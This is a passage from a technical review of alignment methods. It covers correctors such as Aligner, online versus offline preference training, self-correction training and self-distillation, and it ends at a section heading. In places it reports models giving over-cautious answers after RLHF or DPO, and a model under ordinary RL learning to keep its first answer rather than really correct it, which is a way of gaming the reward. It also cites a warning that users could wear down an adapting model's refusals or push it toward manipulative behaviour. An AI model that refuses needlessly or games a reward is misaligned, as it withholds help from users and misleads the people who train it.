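The published abstract of *Aligner* reports an average improvement of 68.9% in helpfulness. This figure matches the average of the table's empathy and summary columns, but the columns labelled helpfulness average 21.9%. The abstract also gives 22.8% for harmlessness, while the table and the preprint give 23.8%.

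Harmlessness improved most for models with little safety training, such as Alpaca-7B. Llama 2 70B Chat had already been through RLHF, and its answers hardly became safer. Enlarging the corrector from 2 to 13 billion parameters helped only modestly, raising average helpfulness from 17.9% to 20.2% and harmlessness from 21.6% to 26.0%.

The corrector did little to improve strong models' answers to factual questions. Correctors of all three sizes slightly lowered GPT-4's result on TruthfulQA. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the 7-billion-parameter corrector improved Llama 2 7B Chat by 12.8% and GPT-4 by 0.1%. A corrector that small can add a warning to GPT-4's answer or soften its tone, but it will rarely find GPT-4's algebra mistakes.

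The GPT-4 judge may favour its own style, since GPT-4 also wrote over half of the training corrections. However, people who compared the answers without knowing which were corrected gave similar results. When the 2-billion-parameter corrector revised GPT-4's answers, they found gains of 14.0% in helpfulness and 25.4% in harmlessness, compared with 12.5% and 29.2% from the GPT-4 judge.

Length may explain some of the gains. The corrector improved Claude 2's helpfulness the most, and it more than tripled the average length of Claude 2's answers. But length can't explain all of the gains, because the corrector shortened Llama 2 70B Chat's answers by about a quarter. On AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that adjusts for length, the 2-billion-parameter corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%.

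Ji and colleagues also compared corrected models with larger ones. Llama 2 7B Chat with a 7-billion-parameter corrector beat Llama 2 13B Chat, with net win rates of 5% to 32%. Llama 2 13B Chat with a 13-billion-parameter corrector lost to Llama 2 70B Chat by 1% to 7%. In these tests, a corrector was at least as good a use of extra parameters as a bigger chat model.

A corrector can still take instructions after training. When the researchers added a request to prioritise empathy or helpfulness, the resulting corrections beat the ordinary ones by 14% to 22%. A request to prioritise harmlessness made almost no difference, perhaps because the corrector already prioritised it.

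### Aligner against SFT, RLHF and DPO

To test whether a corrector works better than training the upstream model itself, Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with SFT, RLHF and DPO, and compared each trained model with the original Alpaca-7B plus a corrector. They repeated the RLHF and DPO comparisons with three public preference datasets, using the preferred answers as the corrector's targets. Each cell gives Aligner's net win rate for helpfulness, then for harmlessness.

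| Training data | Against SFT | Against RLHF | Against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50,000 corrections | 23.1 / 0.4 | 24.4 / 21.9 | 49.1 / 0.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | not tested | 8.7 / 8.8 | 33.3 / 27.0 |
| HH-RLHF | not tested | 9.6 / 3.4 | 5.6 / 30.9 |
| UltraFeedback | not tested | 25.5 / 13.1 | 27.2 / 6.1 |

Aligner did better in every comparison, though two of the margins are practically zero. Training Alpaca on the correction data with SFT or DPO made it about as harmless as Aligner did, but less helpful. Ji and colleagues noticed that models trained with RLHF or DPO tended to give cautious answers or to miss dangers they should have pointed out.

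The training settings were not equal, however. The corrector's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 2 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times the rate for SFT and DPO. Since all the runs made three passes over the data, the SFT and DPO models may have learned too little. The SFT stage of OLMo 2 used a peak rate ten times that of this SFT baseline. Aligner also used two 7-billion-parameter models in sequence to produce each answer, while the other methods used one. The comparison shows that a corrector can compete with direct training on a weak model, but it isn't good evidence that a corrector is better.

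### When the upstream model can correct itself

A capable model may not need a separate corrector, because it can revise its own answers when asked. Ji and colleagues tested two ways to do this without training. One used the revision prompts from Constitutional AI, and the other had the model criticise its answer before improving it. Each cell again gives the net win rate over the original answers, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness.

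| Upstream model | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-critique | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.0 / 9.7 | 26.6 / 15.3 | 17.5 / 26.9 |
| Alpaca2-7B | 20.0 / 24.1 | 30.1 / 14.4 | 36.6 / 58.9 |
| Beaver-7B | 5.0 / 7.7 | 12.8 / −11.6 | 15.4 / 9.0 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | −0.5 / 27.4 | 15.0 / 11.1 | 17.8 / 19.5 |

The three weaker models gained more helpfulness from Aligner than from their own revisions, while GPT-4, the strongest, gained more from its own revisions. If that pattern continued, a small corrector would be of little use for improving the content of answers from models much stronger than GPT-4.

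Aligner still did more for GPT-4's harmlessness, but it is unclear how much safer the answers became. GPT-4 often refused dangerous requests in a single sentence. When a user asked for brothels in Tokyo, for example, it declined to help, and the 13-billion-parameter Aligner model replaced the refusal with a paragraph about legality, consent and meeting people at local events. Neither answer would help anyone do harm. But the GPT-4 judge was instructed to avoid ties as far as possible, so it would usually pick a winner even when both answers were harmless.

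Self-correction in a newer model can greatly raise or lower accuracy, depending on the procedure. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark study, tested several procedures on DeepSeek-V3. With Self-Refine, in which a model comments on its answer and then revises it, accuracy rose from 31% to 51% on the difficult science questions of GPQA and by 4 points to 99% on the maths problems of GSM8K. Another procedure, Reflexion, lowered the GSM8K score by 25 points. Part of the gain on GPQA may come from the extra reasoning that revision involves. These tests measure correct answers, so they don't show whether a strong model can also judge its own safety.

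### Trained correctors and prompted ones

Another alternative to Aligner is to ask an ordinary chat model to correct answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), an IBM study, compared Aligner-7B with chat models of about the same size that had not been specially trained to correct answers. Each model corrected answers from three base models, which had not been trained to be helpful or safe.

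A panel of three reward models preferred Aligner's version to the original answer 86.5% of the time, averaged over six sets of questions. The figures for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct were 87.4% and 87.5%. With a panel of three language models as judges, the figures were about 92% for Aligner and Mistral and 97% for Llama. The reward models preferred the changes made by ethical-aligner, another specially trained corrector, only 36% of the time, so by that measure it usually made answers worse.

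The judges in each panel agreed only weakly, and the untrained upstream models' answers left much room for improvement. Even so, the results suggest that Aligner's training on 50,000 triples added little to the correcting ability that general chat training already provides.

Azmat and colleagues also measured how well Aligner distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones by checking which answers it rewrote, because it should copy an answer that needs no change. On the XSTest benchmark, it heavily rewrote almost 90% of the harmful answers. But only 46% to 54% of the answers it heavily rewrote were harmful, depending on how similarity to the original was measured. Some of the other rewrites may have been improvements, since Aligner is also meant to make answers more helpful, but a developer can't assume that it leaves good answers alone.

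The best test with recent upstream models also used a prompted corrector. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), Jiang, Tan and colleagues studied the reports that AI agents write after long tasks, such as running experiments or comparing subscription prices. These reports often refer to files the user has never seen or use labels the agent made up during the task. The researchers counted a report as a failure if the user couldn't interpret it, it was in the wrong language, or it didn't answer the request. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified the reports, and its labels matched the majority of human annotators about as well as individual annotators' labels did.

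DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, rewrote reports from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its prompt contained the user's request, the full record of the agent's work, the original report and a list of what a good report must include. The table compares this rewriting with giving the agent the same list before it wrote its report.

| | Original report | Agent given the list | Rewritten by DeepSeek V4 Pro |
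|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, all eight models | 52% | 43% | 36% |
| Failure rate, Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 53% | 47% |
| Errors and omissions per report, all eight models | 1.41 | 1.07 | 1.13 |

GPT-5.6 Sol started with the lowest failure rate, and rewriting still cut it from 25% to 13%. In a blind check of 83 pairs of reports, the share of human annotators who failed a report dropped from 52% to 32% after rewriting. A corrector can therefore help even strong models from 2026, at least with clarity.

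The study doesn't show as clearly that the corrector had to be a different model. Jiang and colleagues also had each agent write its report in a fresh conversation, with the same list and the record of its work, and the failure rate was 42%. But in that condition the agent wrote a new report, while DeepSeek had an existing draft to improve. The study didn't test an agent that rewrites its own draft using the list. It also didn't measure safety, so it can't show whether a corrector would make such models less harmful.

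### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner can't start until the upstream model has finished, so the user waits for a complete draft before seeing anything. It also has to write the entire final answer. If the upstream model makes a mistake in the second line of a proof, a small corrector has to fix that line and redo everything that follows from it.

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tackled both problems by correcting answers one sentence at a time. The upstream model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the upstream model continues from the corrected text. The larger upstream model does most of the reasoning, and the corrector only has to revise its sentences where needed. Strong models produced the training data by revising the last sentence of unfinished answers, with instructions to replace bad sentences, improve mediocre ones and keep good ones.

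With Stream Aligner, an 8-billion-parameter corrector raised Llama 3 70B Instruct's accuracy on MATH problems by about 3.5 points. A corrector as large as the upstream model raised it only slightly more, by 3.6 points after 15 rounds of correction. In Lou and colleagues' tests on the same task, the original Aligner method needed a 70-billion-parameter corrector to match a 2-billion-parameter Stream Aligner. In a separate comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Stream Aligner added 5.8 points and DPO added 0.3, while SFT lowered accuracy by 0.5. Stream Aligner also produced its first word in a tenth of the time Aligner took.

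The results on helpfulness and harmlessness are less convincing. The abstract reports gains of up to 41.2% and 36.0% for a 2-billion-parameter corrector with Llama 2 70B Chat. Both figures come from the seventh round of correction:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, net win rate (%) | 63.2 | 70.9 | 76.1 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 27.9 | 17.5 | 9.9 |
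| Harmlessness, net win rate (%) | −29.2 | −32.7 | 9.7 | −23.1 | −13.0 | −12.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 22.2 |

In five of the first six rounds, the judge rated the corrected answers more harmful than the originals. Harmlessness then jumped by 48 points in a single round, which Lou and colleagues attribute to an unstable evaluation. They think helpfulness declined because the answers became too wordy. A variant corrected a few sentences, wrote the rest of the answer without stopping and then made a final correction. It did better on both measures after only three rounds, with 46.4% and 50.0%.

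Lou and colleagues compare these results with 21.3% and 7.2% for the original Aligner. Those numbers match the 2-billion-parameter Aligner's results on HarmfulQA, but Stream Aligner was tested on questions from other datasets. The maths experiments are better evidence that correcting one sentence at a time helps, because they used the same problems for every method.

### Reweighting each word

Aligner may also correct a draft poorly if the draft is unlike those in its training data, and correcting by the sentence doesn't remove this weakness. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) avoids it with the Residual Alignment Model, in which the small model helps choose each token as the answer is being written, so it never reads a finished draft.

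At each position, the upstream model proposes several candidate tokens. The small model, called the residual aligner, gives its own probability for each, and the system samples in proportion to the product of the two:

$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the upstream model gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "4" a probability of 0.2, and the residual aligner gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.06 for "8" and 0.12 for "4", so "4" becomes twice as likely. The user sees each word as soon as it is chosen from the combined probabilities.

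Reweighting token by token is generally not equivalent to reweighting complete answers in the same way, although the paper treats it as if it were. Choosing one token at a time ignores what comes later, so it can pick a token that is likely under both models even if no continuation is likely under both.

Training raises the residual aligner's probability for good answers and slightly lowers it for answers typical of the upstream model. In the experiments, the strength of the second effect hardly mattered, even when it was close to zero, so the residual aligner is much like a small model after ordinary SFT.

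In the main tests, a 1-billion-parameter aligner worked with Llama 3.1 8B and a 3-billion-parameter one with Qwen2.5 14B. The researchers also trained Aligners of the same sizes. GPT-4 compared each system's answers with the preferred answers in the HH-RLHF dataset. The table gives length-adjusted win rates, in percent, for helpfulness and then harmlessness.

| Upstream model | Alone | With a small Aligner | With a residual aligner |
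|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | 58.6 / 65.3 | 50.5 / 48.9 | 61.1 / 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after DPO | 68.0 / 73.1 | 55.3 / 70.1 | 72.2 / 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B after SFT | 61.5 / 61.0 | 60.4 / 58.9 | 64.8 / 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B after DPO | 74.5 / 71.4 | 60.1 / 62.3 | 75.4 / 74.8 |

The residual aligner raised all eight scores, but with only 300 test examples, several of the gains could be chance. The small Aligner lowered all eight, some by far more than chance could explain. It also reduced helpfulness more when the upstream model was better. With Qwen, helpfulness fell by 1 point after SFT and 14 points after DPO.

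*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* offers two explanations. A very small Aligner has to write the whole final answer and tends to repeat itself. It had also learned to correct the rejected answers in the dataset, which differed from the upstream models' drafts. These Aligners were smaller than most of the ones Ji and colleagues tested, so the result doesn't contradict theirs. But it suggests that putting a small corrector behind a much stronger model is risky, since rewriting a good draft can easily make it worse.

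The residual aligner can't always replace Aligner, because it must have exactly the same token vocabulary as the model it corrects. This usually means that both models must come from the same family.

### Reusing the upstream model's work

A separate corrector also has to process the whole conversation from the beginning, even though the upstream model has just done so. A language model caches intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them every time it generates a new one. The corrector normally can't use the upstream model's cache because its weights are different.

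Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) at IBM solved this in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* by building the correctors into the upstream model. They used LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. An ordinary adapter changes how the model processes every token, so the old cache becomes useless. IBM's version, activated LoRA, switches on only after a special sequence of tokens. The original weights process everything before that sequence, so the cache remains valid.

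After the model drafts an answer, one adapter, the router, classifies it as harmless or as showing one of six kinds of harm, such as profanity, social bias or violence. If the router finds harm, it switches on the adapter for that kind, which writes a new answer. Developers can cover another kind of harm by training a new adapter and retraining the router, without changing the rest of the system.

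Campbell and colleagues built the training data from three public safety datasets by pairing harmful answers with safe answers to the same question. Most of the safe answers are not edits of the harmful ones, so the adapters learn to replace bad answers more than to repair them.

On all three datasets, the router scored above 80% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, even in a model with only 2 billion parameters. Of the models that the researchers prompted to do the same job without training them for it, only Gemma 12B matched the router, and only on two of the datasets. The labels came from another IBM model, Granite Guardian, so the score measures agreement with that model, not with people.

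Judges usually preferred the correcting adapters' versions to the harmful originals, but IBM's ordinary Granite chat models did about as well when asked to correct the same answers. As with Aligner, the special training added little to what a prompted chat model could do, so the adapters are harder to justify by the quality of their answers.

The clear benefit was speed. In five-turn conversations, the delay before the router and the corrector produced their first token stayed constant with activated LoRA, but grew with ordinary adapters as the conversation got longer. Campbell and colleagues expect the activated adapters to run 7 to 20 times faster than ordinary ones, but they take that range from earlier work on activated LoRA, not from their own measurements.

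The system can handle only one kind of harm per answer, so a reply that is both violent and biased may remain one or the other. It also lacks Aligner's main convenience, because an adapter can reuse only its own model's cache. Developers therefore need access to that model and must train a new set of adapters for each model.

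## Training on the model's own outputs

Training changes the answers a model gives, so a dataset collected beforehand gradually stops matching the model. Suppose the stored preference pairs about paracetamol prefer 4 grams a day to 8. DPO soon makes "8" unlikely, but the model may start to write "4 grams every six hours", which is 16 grams a day. No pair contains that answer, so further training on the same pairs may never correct it. Stored corrections have the same weakness, because they fix the mistakes of the model that wrote the drafts.

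Reinforcement learning samples new answers during training, so the new mistake would appear among them, and a good reward model would give it a low score. But the reward model learned from the same earlier comparisons, so it isn't obvious what new answers can add if no person judges them.

### Why the two routes should lead to the same place

RLHF and DPO can start from identical preference pairs, but RLHF first trains a reward model on them. By a basic result in information theory, the reward model can lose information from the pairs but can't add any. Sampling answers from the model doesn't produce new human judgements either. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why RLHF nevertheless tends to give better models.

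They first proved that the two routes are equivalent under ideal conditions. Suppose every score the reward model can represent is the log-probability of the answer under some policy. Fitting the reward model then means finding the policy π̂ whose log-probabilities best explain people's choices. Direct training on the pairs finds the same π̂. Reinforcement learning, with a bonus H(π) for variety in place of the usual KL penalty, then maximises

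$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)\bigr] + H(\pi) = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$$

This is largest when π equals π̂, so reinforcement learning only recovers the policy that the reward model already contained. With a reference model and a few more assumptions, the same argument implies that RLHF and DPO give the same result, as they did in the two-answer paracetamol example.

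Swamy and colleagues then tested this on Pythia models that summarised Reddit posts. They used DPO for both the offline and online versions to rule out differences between algorithms. The offline version trained on the stored human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on those same comparisons, used it to score 25 summaries of each post written by the policy, and made the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries a new pair. Both versions used the same starting model, settings and number of training steps.

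Online training still had the higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, and its lead stayed at about 10 to 12 points when the researchers varied the amount of human data. A round of online training also improved a model that had already gone through offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the stored pairs did.

### A judge is easier to learn than a writer

Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations for the gap and found none of them sufficient.

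| Possible explanation | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model that learned from the old pairs |
| Online training stays closer to the reference model | Both versions used the same penalty |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Adding prompts until there were almost three times as many barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved on offline DPO when all the pairs came from one model |
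| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They were also more accurate on familiar ones, which needs explaining too |

The last row comes from a comparison of two reward models built from the same network and data. One gave the whole answer a single score. The other computed its score as a sum of token log-probabilities, as DPO's implicit reward does. The single-score model predicted held-out human choices more accurately and was better at picking the best of many summaries.

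Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging is often simpler than writing. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks can learn simple rules from less data, a reward model can learn the rule from a limited set of comparisons, and reinforcement learning can then find a policy that satisfies it. Offline training has to find the policy directly, searching through many that aren't the best response to any simple rule.

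This is compatible with the proof of equivalence. In principle, every reward function has a best policy and every policy corresponds to a reward function. But finding the best policy for a reward takes a reinforcement learning run, while computing a policy's implicit reward only requires taking a logarithm. DPO fits that implicit reward, so it has to learn the policy, which is harder to learn than the reward.

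Some direct evidence suggests that judging summaries is simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose among summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. The researchers also looked for tasks where judging should be no easier than writing, since online training should have no advantage there. One task was writing two-word summaries, where online training added only about 1 point. The other was writing summaries to score well on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the right order. Judging this perfectly would require knowing the reference summary, and a writer who knew it could just copy it. Online training didn't help on this task, although another pass of offline training raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

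These results fit the explanation but don't exclude others. With two-word summaries, 25 samples can't differ much. A reward model that learned ROUGE-L poorly for any reason would also give bad labels. If the explanation is right, the gap should close once there is enough human data, but it didn't narrow at any dataset size the researchers tried. They infer that the dataset was far too small, so that part of the theory remains untested. All the experiments used one family of models and one kind of task.

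The argument would also apply to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on corrections, since it too trains the writer directly. But a correction contains a good answer, while a comparison only shows which of two answers is better, so the two methods could need quite different amounts of data.

### How fresh the answers have to be

Online training can use new samples from the model at every step or only occasionally. In a Meta study, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often DPO used new samples and compared the results with GRPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on maths problems, with answers checked by a program, and separately on ordinary user requests, with responses scored by an existing reward model.

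The offline version also trained on Llama's own answers, but it sampled all of them before training began. It used the same scorer as the others, so the main difference was when the answers were sampled. The table gives accuracy on 500 competition problems and results on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, all in percent. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

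| Training | Maths | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Every version with fresh answers beat offline DPO. On maths, the differences among those versions were within the margin of error, and updating the sampling model only every 100 steps worked just as well, at 58.9%. On open-ended requests, training was unstable at that interval. GRPO scored lower than online DPO on AlpacaEval but higher on Arena-Hard, so neither algorithm was clearly better.

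In these experiments, fresh samples mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The result doesn't settle whether Swamy and colleagues are right about the cause. In the maths runs, a program checked new solutions and supplied correct labels that no earlier dataset contained, so the information-theory puzzle doesn't arise. Lanchantin and colleagues also tested only one starting model, and they found that the reward model for open-ended requests was biased towards long answers, although both benchmarks are designed to correct for length.

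### Teaching a model to fix its own mistakes

Stale data causes a particular problem when a model is learning to correct its own answers. In 2024, models that tried to revise their answers without outside help often made them worse. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt each maths problem twice. Between attempts, they told it to look for errors but didn't say whether its first answer was right.

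"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" compares SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method, with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. One trains the model on its own successful revisions. The other trains it on wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problem, as if the model had corrected itself.

| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct |
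|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| SFT on successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

One reason SFT failed was that the model's mistakes changed during training. As training on the paired answers continued, the model got better at correcting stored first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. Results were similar on programming tasks, where a model trained on paired answers repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs by another model, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while SCoRe's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. A separate corrector such as Aligner avoids part of this problem, because the upstream model doesn't change while the corrector learns.

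The other reason was that the models learned not to change their answers. When Kumar and colleagues added examples in which both attempts were right, the model trained on pairs stopped correcting its answers, and its first and second attempts both scored 55.0%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains on fresh samples, but it also produced a model that gave the best first answer it could and then hardly changed it. On the training problems, that strategy can earn as much reward as real correction. SCoRe therefore began by training only the second attempt, with a strong KL penalty to keep the first one as it was. It then trained both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and an equal penalty for the reverse. Leaving out either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the improvement between attempts.

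Gemini 1.5 is long out of date, and some newer models improve their answers through prompting alone. The study is still useful as a warning about correction data, because a model can learn to fix the errors in its training set without learning to fix its own.

### What the model forgets

Fine-tuning on a new task can damage older skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, using either SFT on answers from an outside source or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Because any method can learn more by forgetting more, they tried dozens of settings for each and compared the best trade-offs. With GRPO, scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed as the model improved at the new task. SFT reached similar results on the new task only with much larger drops on those benchmarks,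 and in maths even small gains came with substantial drops.

They traced the difference to how far training moved the model, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Most tasks have many equally good solutions, and some are much closer to the original model than others. Suppose the model gives the right paracetamol dose in plain words 15% of the time, gives it in formal medical wording 5% of the time, and gives the wrong dose otherwise. A policy that is always right can use any mix of the two wordings, but the one closest to the original model keeps the three-to-one ratio, with a KL divergence of log(1/0.2), or 1.6. If every SFT target uses the formal wording, training moves the model toward a policy with a divergence of log(1/0.05), or 3.0. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model samples, so it tends to reach a solution close to the original model.

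Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Any digit of the right kind counted as a correct answer, so they could calculate which set of correct labels was nearest to the network's original behaviour. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models.

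So SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL. How much the model forgets depends on how much the target answers differ from what it would write itself. This is an argument for training on light corrections to the model's own drafts, although the study didn't test corrections.

A model can still forget skills when it trains on fresh samples of its own outputs. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama on open-ended requests with online DPO, its accuracy on maths problems fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Their reward model gave high scores to different behaviour from what maths requires, and online training can change a model a lot if the reward keeps reinforcing the same change.

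### Fine-tuning on the best of several samples

If fresh answers are what matters, developers may be able to keep the simple SFT loss and change only the source of the targets. *SuperHF* tested this in 2023. Its method typically samples 16 answers to a prompt and uses a reward model to pick the best. It then takes one SFT step on that answer, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model, and repeats the process with the updated model.

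This is still reinforcement learning in a limited sense, because the model samples its own answers and a reward determines which ones it learns from. The update is the same as a policy gradient that gives the best answer an advantage of 1 and all the others 0. Unlike PPO or GRPO, it never directly lowers the probability of a bad answer.

On LLaMA-7B, after some instruction training, SuperHF scored higher than PPO on a reward model that neither had trained against. GPT-4 also ranked the SuperHF model first overall among eight models, but that ranking was unreliable because GPT-4's preferences were circular. It preferred the SuperHF model to Alpaca, Alpaca to a model fine-tuned on people's chosen answers, and that model to the SuperHF model.

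Without the KL penalty, the method reached its highest scores by giving nearly the same answer to different prompts. In the researchers' first implementation, it also took about six times as long to train as PPO, although they spent months finding settings that worked for PPO.

### Learning from feedback on fresh answers

Self-distillation also trains on fresh answers, but it can use comments or error messages instead of a score from a reward model. Suppose the policy writes the 8-gram paracetamol reply and a pharmacist comments, "That's twice the safe limit." The same model, with that comment added to its prompt, then serves as the teacher, as in the earlier example about whether water is wet. At the point where the reply states the dose, the probabilities might be as follows.

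| Next token | Without the comment | With the comment | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.5 |
| "4" | 0.20 | 0.90 | +1.5 |
| Any other | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.4 |

If f is the feedback, the loss adds up the divergence between the two distributions over the whole reply:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

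Training holds the teacher's probabilities fixed and adjusts only the probabilities the model gives without the comment. In this example, the gradient raises the raw score of "4" with a strength of 0.59 and lowers that of "8" with a strength of 0.61. SFT on the pharmacist's correction did much the same, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, but here the correct dose came from the model's own predictions given the comment, so nobody had to write it. At "grams", the comment doesn't change the model's distribution, so the gradient is zero.

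Hübotter and colleagues show that this update is a policy gradient in which the log-ratio in the table serves as the advantage. The method therefore samples and updates as reinforcement learning does, but it doesn't maximise a measured reward. Instead, it moves the model towards the outputs it would produce given the feedback, so training reinforces any misinterpretation of a comment.

The researchers tested the method on competition programming with Qwen3-8B. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a successful solution if the model had found one in the same group of samples. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and self-distillation reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many samples. Part of the gain came from the richer feedback alone. The method still did better than GRPO when the researchers averaged the advantages over each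 answer, so that every token in it had the same advantage, as in GRPO.

They also had the teacher write complete answers and used the successful ones for SFT. This reached 42.7%, which was worse than training on the model's own attempts. The methods differed less in forgetting. The average score on other tasks fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with self-distillation, 41.8 with GRPO and 41.4 with SFT. The gap between SFT and reinforcement learning is much smaller than Shenfeld and colleagues found, perhaps because these SFT targets came from the same model and were already close to what it would write.

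The method needs a model that can use feedback well. It did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The teacher also has to change more slowly than the model it teaches, or training eventually breaks down.

The form of the feedback matters too. Kara and Ersoy found that showing the teacher a complete reference solution lowered the probability of steps that were already right, simply because the solution expressed them differently. A critique worked better if it copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote only what was wrong. They tested only one 1.7-billion-parameter model on 30 problems, but the finding fits the case for small edits.

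### Learning from the revised answer

A model can also learn from a new answer that it writes after reading the feedback. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* by Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered a question, read a critique by a much larger Qwen3 model, and tried again. Training then raised or lowered the probability of giving the second answer on the first try, without the critique.

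Each revision's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that one in five first attempts is right but all five revisions are. Each revision then gets an advantage of 0.8. If the researchers had instead subtracted the average reward of the revisions, as GRPO normally would, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the revisions.

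This method lies between SFT and reinforcement learning. If the advantage is 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one, the method becomes SFT on successful revisions. Making it an exact policy gradient for first attempts requires multiplying each update by the revision's probability without the critique, divided by its probability with the critique. These ratios can become extreme in long answers. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving them out and accepting some bias.

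On a puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, the new method raised the model's first-attempt accuracy from 6% to 80%. GRPO without critiques reached 37%. GRPO that rewarded both attempts reached 35%, because the model learned to use critiques without getting better at answering unaided. The gains were much smaller on competition maths, where the new method reached 55% and the two versions of GRPO reached 53% and 52%. In both areas, the new method did better than SFT on successful revisions and better than training with critiques that indicated only whether the answer was right.

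Of the results here, these come closest to a direct test of supervised correction against reinforcement learning on the same corrected answers. They suggest that keeping the reward works better, at least where correctness is easy to check. However, the critic was a stronger model with 235 billion parameters, so Song and colleagues can't show how well the method would work without one.

### Learning from what users say next

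In self-distillation, a user's next message can replace the pharmacist's comment at a much lower cost. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on logged conversations with older models, it improved on all five benchmarks they report, by 0.8 to 2.6 points, even though it hadn't written the answers itself. Others had already filtered these conversations for useful feedback. With unfiltered conversations, the gains were smaller and the score on hard maths and coding requests fell slightly.

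The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard requests. When the researchers used ordinary SFT to train it on the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. This shows that the improvement came from the users' replies and not from imitating the logged answers. It isn't a comparison with supervised correction, because nobody had corrected those answers, and users were unhappy with the model in more than half of the conversations.

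Fresh answers played a larger part in their experiments on personal preferences. A simulated user who liked short, casual summaries replied to each answer, and the model updated itself after every exchange. After 50 exchanges, a judge chose its summaries over the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted. The same model both simulated the user and judged the summaries, so real users might favor the updated model less often.

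Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could gradually steer a model that adapts this quickly towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour. The update responds to whatever the next message makes more likely, whether that message is a fair complaint or an attempt to wear down the model's refusals.

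## Which methods need access to the weights

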